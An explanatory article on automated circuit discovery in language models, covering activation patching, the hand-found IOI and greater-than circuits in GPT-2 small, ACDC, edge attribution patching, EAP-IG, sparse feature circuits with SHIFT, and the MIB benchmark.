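# Automated circuit discovery: ACDC, attribution patching and sparse feature circuits

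## What a circuit is, and two that were found by hand

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. People can train a network to do this without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer a trained network's internals into steps a person can follow. Many researchers in the field organise their work around circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that its discoverers claim carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm to search for these subgraphs.

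Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments in which each result suggested the next. By the end, they could assign a job to most parts of the circuit. But according to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), such work takes so much effort and expertise that it hardly extends to larger models or varied tasks. Dictionary learning, which scales better, uses a second network to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of learned features, each ideally with a single readable meaning. Marks, Rager and colleagues used it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) to produce thousands of circuits without human supervision, but the nodes of those circuits are learned features rather than the parts from which the model is built. Automated search, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats as a response to the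 limits of manual analysis, promised to keep the model's own parts as nodes and make the search through them faster.

### The transformer as a graph

Two of the most studied circuits found by hand are in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, like most current language models, and each of its 12 layers contains 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from a name near the start to the last word. An MLP processes each position separately.

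Heads and MLPs exchange results through a shared channel, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream is the running sum of everything so far, so whatever a head writes in layer 2 is still there for layer 9 to read, unless a component in between has cancelled it. Every component therefore has a direct connection to every later one, and we can treat the model as a graph with components as nodes and connections as edges.

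The graph is dense. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, counting three separate inputs for each head: the query (what the head looks for), the key (what the query is matched against at each position) and the value (the content the head copies). With one input per head, the total would be under 12,000. A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges.

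### Patching and ablation

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store ...", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt names two people and then repeats one of them (the subject, John), and the correct continuation is the other (the indirect object, Mary). Success is usually measured by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score the model gives a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities. A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names.

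Activation patching tests whether a part of the model matters to that choice. It uses a corrupted prompt, which is a near copy of the clean one with the crucial fact changed, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store ...", where no name is the right answer. The experimenter first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the clean prompt and overwrites the output of one head with the saved value. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that head's original output helped the model favor Mary. Repeating this for every head shows which ones take part.

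Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that what the method finds depends on what the corruption changes. If the only change is that Mary now gives the milk, patching picks out components that carry the identity or position of the indirect object. A component that only registers that a name should come next has the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

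The direction of patching also matters. Copying corrupted values into a clean run shows which parts are necessary, while copying clean values into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If component C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one leaves the output intact because the other still works. The IOI circuit contains this kind of redundancy.

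Ablating a node, such as a head that copies "Mary" towards the output, or an edge means removing the information in it. One way to do this is to patch in a corrupted value.

- **Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero. This is crude, since zero has no special meaning inside the network and later components may rely on the head's usual average output.
- **Mean ablation** substitutes the head's average over many prompts. What varies between prompts disappears and what stays constant survives, leaving something like "a name, nobody in particular".
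- **Resample ablation** substitutes the value from another prompt, so the head might now deliver "Alice". The substitute is at least a value that the head really produces on some input.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what a single later component receives.

### Faithfulness

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

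faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference. The full model scores m(M), the model with everything outside the circuit ablated scores m(C), and m(∅) is the score of the empty circuit, that is, the model with all its components ablated. With invented numbers: let the full model have a logit difference of 4, the circuit 2.5 and the empty circuit 1. Faithfulness is (2.5 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.5. The circuit recovers half of what ablation can take away. A value of 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 can also occur, when a circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

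Older figures are often calculated without the subtraction. On the same invented numbers, the plain ratio m(C) / m(M) would be 62.5%, because it counts the 1 that remained after everything was removed as part of the circuit's contribution. The best-known faithfulness figure, 87% for the IOI circuit, is a plain ratio.

### The indirect object circuit

That figure comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated IOI sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

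Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen target and held the other heads at their clean values to exclude effects through intermediate heads. The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names.

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the answer. Three of them, the name mover heads, act at the end of the prompt, where on average they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the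 negative name mover heads, attend to names in the same way but lower the score of whatever they attend to, so patching them made the model more confident in the right answer. It is unclear why a trained model would contain such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the loss when the model is wrong by making its predictions less confident.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards to find why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first. These heads use two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position, which Wang and colleagues separated by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Inverting the name signal alone cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while inverting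 the position signal alone cut it to −0.99, so the model favoured John.

The S-inhibition heads get their information from earlier heads. Three duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and detect the repeat. Four induction heads provide similar information less directly. An induction head normally continues a repeated pattern, so if B followed A earlier in the text, it predicts B when A appears again. Here the induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first "John". They rely on two previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.

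The last class, the backup name mover heads, was a surprise. Suspecting redundancy, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the job. They identified eight of these backups, most of which contribute little while the regular name movers work. They guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, had led the model to develop them. Whatever the cause, testing parts one at a time will understate the importance of any part that has a backup.

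This brought the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Wang and colleagues then set it three tests.

The first was faithfulness. They mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, averaging over the three-name sentences within each template to keep the grammar intact. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value. They left the MLPs running normally, although in a separate experiment the model failed the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% also depends heavily on how the ablation is done.

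The second test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike when the same set of heads is knocked out of both. They did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for damaging sets found some that produced a gap of as much as 3.09 between the two, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The circuit was clearly missing something, but Wang and colleagues could not tell what, because these sets mixed heads from several classes. The third test, minimality, checks whether each head makes a difference in at least one setting, and every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

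Faithfulness alone was not enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 0.46 of their more thorough circuit. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, though both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

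They also used the explanation to design inputs that should mislead the model. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model wrongly preferred the subject 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, whereas an extra mention of John lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

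### The greater-than circuit

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found another circuit in GPT-2 small in which the MLPs are central. Their prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" (later papers sometimes shorten this to "The war lasted from 1517 to 15"). For 1732, any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Because many answers are right, comparing two tokens is not enough, so they used the probability difference, which is the total probability on years after the start year minus the total on the start year and earlier years. It ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

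They made the corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that favours years above 32 on the original prompt will then favour all years above 01, including wrong answers, so the probability difference falls.

Path patching back from the output identified the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) and one attention head. MLPs have no access to earlier positions, so attention heads had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Tracing back through the MLPs brought the number of such heads to seven. To see what each part contributes, Hanna and colleagues treated its output as scores for the next token. The heads' output spikes at the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above it, and MLP 11 does so for roughly the next fifty. MLP 8 contributes mostly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output reduced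 performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. In MLP 10, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together compute a rough version of greater-than, though no single neuron does.

To test the circuit, they fed clean prompts to its paths and the 01 prompts to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%). This is again a plain ratio, without subtracting the score of an empty circuit. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the probability difference was −36.6%. The model now gave more probability to wrong years than to correct ones, which is good evidence that the circuit is necessary as well as largely sufficient.

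Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges but only 67.8% on a rising list of years, where they had to add another MLP and two more heads to reach 90.3%. The model also uses the same circuit on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts years after 1732.

Both circuits involved much human judgement. Wang and colleagues describe their selection of eight backup heads, with a cut-off at a 2% effect, as arbitrary. Hanna and colleagues left the inputs to the attention heads out of their main circuit and covered them in an appendix, because queries, keys and values each need separate tracing. The two teams also used different interventions. Wang's team ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages over prompts, while Hanna's team swapped in values from corrupted prompts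 along particular paths. Conmy and colleagues later included both circuits among the reference answers they used to score their search algorithm.

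## ACDC, edge attribution patching and EAP-IG

Conmy and colleagues describe three steps that researchers had been using to find circuits by hand. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a measure of success. They then decide what counts as a node, which could be a whole attention head, a single neuron, or a head at one position in the text. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove every part and connection that the behaviour doesn't need. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) automates only this last step. A person still has to carry out the first two steps and work out afterwards what each remaining part does.

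### ACDC

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Cut the edge, by giving the node the value that the edge carries on the corrupted prompt.
2. Run the model and compare its predictions with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when the two are identical.
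3. If the cut raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

The edges that remain at the end form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges it cut earlier.

Each test takes one forward pass, a run of the model from input to output. Testing every edge separately in GPT-2 small therefore takes on the order of 10,000 forward passes, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). One ACDC search on IOI took eight minutes on an A100 GPU, with a single input per head to keep the graph small. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

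ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task. One run kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belong to the circuit previously found by hand, and the run recovered all five of that circuit's component types. However, the circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues coded it, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

How well a single run performs also depends on the threshold. To compare methods across thresholds, Conmy and colleagues treated the hand-found circuit as correct and computed, for each threshold, the share of the circuit's edges that the method found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a method that separates the two kinds of edge perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing.

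"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two older methods adapted to circuit discovery. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect and keeps the top ones. Each method ran once with KL divergence and once with the task's own measure.

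| Task | Measure | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |

With KL divergence, ACDC did best on both tasks. With the task measures, it came last on both and did worse than chance on greater-than. The 68-edge run, which is the best-known result, used the probability difference, the setting in which ACDC was weakest overall.

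A high AUC can overstate how well a method recovers the circuit, because so few edges belong to it. On the greater-than task, wrongly including 1% of the other edges would add about 320 edges, more than the reference circuit contains.

The task measures do badly because a circuit can score higher than the model it comes from. Removing an edge from a negative name mover head raises the logit difference, so ACDC counts the removal as no loss and discards the edge. Some of the circuits it found this way had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model, including one that improves the task score, but it only partly solves the problem. At one threshold ACDC found nine heads, all in the hand-found IOI circuit, but no negative name movers. These appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about a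 fourteenth of that value, which also added many heads outside the IOI circuit.

ACDC also handles redundancy poorly. Suppose a node has two parents, A and B, both active on the clean prompt, and either one is enough to activate it (an OR gate). If ACDC tests A first, removing A doesn't change the output, so ACDC drops it. Removing B then does change the output, so ACDC keeps B. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the prompt, but it includes only one of the two causes, and which one depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with such a gate, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs. Head importance scoring found neither, because when both inputs are active, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

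### Edge attribution patching

ACDC is slow because every test needs its own run of the model. In 2023 Neel Nanda described a shortcut called attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

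Let z be the value that an edge carries on the clean prompt, z′ its value on the corrupted prompt, and L the measure of success. Real patching replaces z with z′ and records the change, L(z′) − L(z). If L were a straight line, that change would equal the distance moved times the slope. EAP treats it as one:

score = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

The first factor is how much the corruption changes the value the edge carries. The second is how sensitive the output is to that value, measured as the slope at the clean value. If the value falls by 2 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1.

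One forward pass on the clean prompt gives z for every edge, and another on the corrupted prompt gives z′. A single backward pass, the computation used to get gradients in training, gives all the slopes. One pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so a small change to any of those edges has the same effect as changing the sum, and they all share one gradient. EAP averages the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top ones, up to a number the user chooses. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, in place of the thousands of runs that ACDC needs.

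Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC on IOI, greater-than and a docstring task, in which a small four-layer model predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. Ranking edges by the absolute size of their scores also allows EAP to include negative heads. On IOI, edges from the name movers tended to have negative scores, since corrupting them hurts the answer, while edges from the negative name movers tended to have positive scores. Edges from earlier heads, such as the induction and S-inhibition heads, had scores centred on zero.

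Surprisingly, EAP beats ACDC even though it only approximates the patching that ACDC performs, and does so poorly. On the docstring task, where the model was small enough to patch every edge, EAP's scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The worst errors that Syed and colleagues examined involved edges from the model's input embeddings, where the effect was nonlinear between the clean and corrupted values. But AUC depends only on whether the circuit's edges rank above the rest, and poor estimates of effect size can still give a useful ranking. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the docstring results further, so Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP first and then ACDC.

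EAP cannot use KL divergence. On the clean prompt, with nothing patched, the two sets of predictions being compared are identical, so the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero. EAP therefore has to use the task measures, which had worked poorly for ACDC.

### EAP-IG

An edge can also have a zero gradient by accident, when the output happens to be flat around the clean value. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed both problems with integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. (Hanna had also led the work on the greater-than circuit.) Their method, EAP-IG, collects gradients at several points between the corrupted input and the clean one, and averages them:

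score = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here gₖ is the gradient when the model runs on a blend of the two inputs, k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. The method blends the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because sentences themselves can't be averaged. With m = 1, the only gradient is the one for the clean input, and the method reduces to EAP.

For example, let the output be L(z) = min(z, 1), which rises with z until z = 1 and is flat after that. Let z be 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

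- **Real patching** takes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1.
- **EAP** looks only at z = 3, where the slope is 0, and gives (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. It misses the edge completely.
- **EAP-IG with five steps** looks at z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, for an average of 0.2, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6.

With more steps, the share of points on the slope approaches one third and the score approaches −1. KL divergence also becomes usable, because the model's predictions on a blended input differ from those on the clean input, so the gradient is no longer zero.

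Hanna and colleagues used five steps, though they found that three were enough on the tasks they checked. They tested the method on six tasks with GPT-2 small and judged it by faithfulness instead of agreement with hand-found circuits. For comparison, they also built circuits from real patching scores, patching each edge separately.

On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off near a faithfulness of 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. This gap did not appear with KL divergence as the measure. On a gender-bias task, which tests whether the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she", both gradient methods again trailed real patching, but only in circuits of up to 500 edges.

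EAP-IG did better than EAP on the other four tasks. Its lead was about 0.1 on greater-than for small circuits, and at least 0.2 on naming the country that a capital belongs to. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, because EAP had given a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which this task needs. On the last task, naming the category of a thing (such as "gems" for diamonds), a 2,000-edge circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful, while EAP's was only half as faithful. Neither of the circuits from real patching did as well as EAP-IG's, which made Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG had left out heads that work against the right answer.

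EAP-IG outperforms EAP, although its errors in estimating the true effects were not consistently smaller. Its scores correlated better with real patching, and its list of the top 50 or so edges was closer to the true one, but its ranking of all edges was worse. Getting the few most important edges right seems to be what matters. EAP-IG beat a cruder method, which averages the gradients at only the clean and corrupted inputs, on just one task, subject–verb agreement.

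EAP-IG also held its advantage on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which have 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They studied whether a model expects a living agent or an inanimate cause to complete a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the". In Qwen 3 4B, a circuit with 1.74% of the edges reached 85% faithfulness. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13% of the edges, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

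### Better scores, and their limits

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes the gradient estimates more accurate by adding a term for how the slope changes as the patched value moves, which requires one more backward pass. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For IOI in GPT-2, the correction cut the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps cut the error to 3%. A single step can overshoot. In Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. Gains on factual recall were small. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error from 53% to 49%.

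Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead actually patch a small sample of components and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the rest. On single prompts, this gave up to 26% less error than spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. It also helped in a 32-billion-parameter model. They note that accurate scores for separate components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit test changes many components at once.

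Even exact patching can rank components badly. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI, in both directions. Copying the clean output of one name mover into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the most of any head. Copying its corrupted output into a clean run, which is the usual test and the one EAP approximates, lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 and ranked the head twelfth, because the rest of the model largely made up for its loss. But patching clean outputs into a corrupted run hides other heads. It ranked only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, because their signals have little effect unless later heads are also working normally.

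One response is to score sets of components together. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) does this, and its method can also hold later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate for a patch. Under ordinary patching of the IOI circuit, the backup name mover heads scored 0.74 as a group and the primary ones 0.14. With compensation blocked, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

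They then turned the idea into a search algorithm and tested it on five tasks in each of three models, scoring it with a summary measure of faithfulness that gives extra weight to small circuits. With one fixed setting per model, it averaged 0.59, ahead of EAP at 0.53 and EAP-IG at 0.48 but level with exact patching of single heads. So far, most of the gain on this measure comes from avoiding the gradient approximation, and little from accounting for interactions. The new method is faster than exact patching on large models, taking about 15 minutes instead of 97 on the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B.

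### Overlap with a known circuit

The AUC figures for ACDC and EAP measure how many of a known circuit's parts a method finds. They do not show that the circuit it returns can do the task. Hanna and colleagues tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%.

A circuit can have nearly all the right nodes and still fail because it lacks an essential edge between them. Measuring the overlap in edges instead of nodes doesn't solve this, because it weights every edge equally. On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and edges with the circuit from real patching than EAP-IG's did. But EAP's circuit was far less faithful, probably because it lacked one edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

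## Sparse feature circuits and their use of dictionary learning

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG return heads, MLPs and the edges between them. Even a perfect list may explain little, because a head or a neuron often has several unrelated functions. (A neuron here is a single number in a component's activation, the list of numbers it outputs.) Marks and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, that responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to anything with capital letters or digits. They could not tell what the neuron contributed to the behaviour they were studying. One likely cause of such mixed responses is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron serves many concepts.

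### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool of dictionary learning, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), tries to undo this mixing. It splits an activation into learned features, a bias and an error:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The bias b is the same for every input, and the error ε(x) is the part of x that the features don't reproduce. Training penalises the size of the error and the total activity of the features. The second penalty pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active on any one token. At the word "teachers", for instance, a plural-noun feature and a school feature might be active, with a small error left over.

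Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. The SAEs' reconstruction errors still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

The features were easier to interpret than neurons, though far from perfectly clear. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers from an AI safety community to rate the interpretability of both from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random features 52.8, and the most important features in a grammar circuit 62.3.

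### From features to a circuit

Because the equation includes the error, its right-hand side equals the original activation exactly. Marks and colleagues could therefore substitute it into the model without changing the output. Every feature and every error term then becomes a node in the graph, and the search runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and choose a measure, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
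2. Estimate from gradients what patching each feature and error node would do. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps, blending each node's own two values where EAP-IG blends the input embeddings.
3. Keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold in absolute size.
4. Score the edges in a similar way, and keep those above a second threshold.

The score of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d has one more factor than the EAP score:

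edge score = (u′ − u) · ∂d/∂u · ∂L/∂d

The added factor is ∂d/∂u, which measures how strongly d responds to u. Suppose u falls by 2, d changes by 0.5 per unit of u, and the measure L changes by 0.3 per unit of d. The score is then −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3. An edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers needs a correction, because some of its effect passes through the attention layer or MLP in between. Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice.

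### Subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which Pythia-70M has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating a few of the feature circuit's nodes destroyed the model's performance, even with every error node left in place, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

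These figures make the features look somewhat better than they are. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because components in earlier layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The comparison of node counts is also uneven, as they acknowledge, because one error node contains everything that an SAE missed in a whole activation, while a neuron is a single number. Part of the circuit's success also depends on these error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Removing those in the residual stream severely reduced faithfulness, although removing only those for attention and MLPs did less damage.

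The circuit they annotated in full is even less faithful. They raised the node threshold to keep it small enough to label by hand, which left 86 nodes for sentences like the one about the athlete. In this circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause that follows it. Attention then moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. This account is clear and plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of under 100 nodes unless this type of sentence needs many more nodes than the others.

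The quantitative faithfulness test did not include IOI or greater-than, so its results do not directly show how feature circuits compare with the circuits found by hand for those tasks.

### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also tested whether feature circuits are useful, with SHIFT, a technique that removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

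The circuit behind the classifier's decisions contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues inspected each one by looking at the text that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, including one that activated on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept the rest, including one that activated on "nurse" and "RN".

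| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest profession accuracy. After retraining on the same biased data, the edited classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues chose those neurons using gender labels, which SHIFT does not use. They could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

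This is the paper's best evidence that the features are useful. It is weaker evidence about circuits, since SHIFT uses the nodes and ignores the edges. A person can also easily tell gender from profession, but other unwanted cues may be harder to recognise.

### Circuits for thousands of behaviours

In the work described so far, someone had to choose each behaviour in advance. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues collected tokens that Pythia-70M predicted confidently and correctly in a large body of text. They grouped the tokens by the model's internal activity or gradients, assuming that similar activity reflects similar mechanisms, and ran the circuit search on each group, which produced thousands of circuits. Because they had no corrupted prompts, they estimated the effect of setting each node to zero.

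One group contained sequences such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", which the model continues with "4". Its circuit combined general features for counting up with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern containing a particular number, such as 3. The group had seemed to show one mechanism but in fact contained several. Examples like this are encouraging, but Marks and colleagues left evaluating the groups and their circuits as an open problem.

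### Two tests in MIB

In 2025, the MIB benchmark tested the choice of unit more broadly. It has two tracks, and SAE features appear in only one.

The circuit track compares ways of finding important components and edges among the model's own parts. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and averaged its distance from 1, so 0 is perfect. Random circuits scored about 0.7. Attribution methods and mask optimisation (a relative of subnetwork probing that selects edges) did best. EAP-IG had the best average, with scores between 0.01 and 0.04 on IOI in four models. But on the harder of two sets of school science questions, it scored 0.22 in Llama-3.1 8B, slightly worse than plain EAP at 0.18. Mask optimisation scored 0.03 on IOI in the two smaller models but needed too much memory for the larger ones.

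The other track concerns causal variables, the intermediate quantities in a proposed algorithm. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might first compute the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. To test a claim about where the model stores that position, researchers copy the relevant part of an activation from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer changed as predicted, averaged over layers and test sets.

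| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Answer position, easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions specifically to match the variable, so its lead is not surprising. Comparing neurons with SAE features is fairer, because Mueller and colleagues selected from both with the same procedure. Averaged over layers, neurons scored higher in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes by only a point. The features came from publicly released SAEs, and better SAEs might score higher, but this is a poor result for a method meant to isolate concepts.

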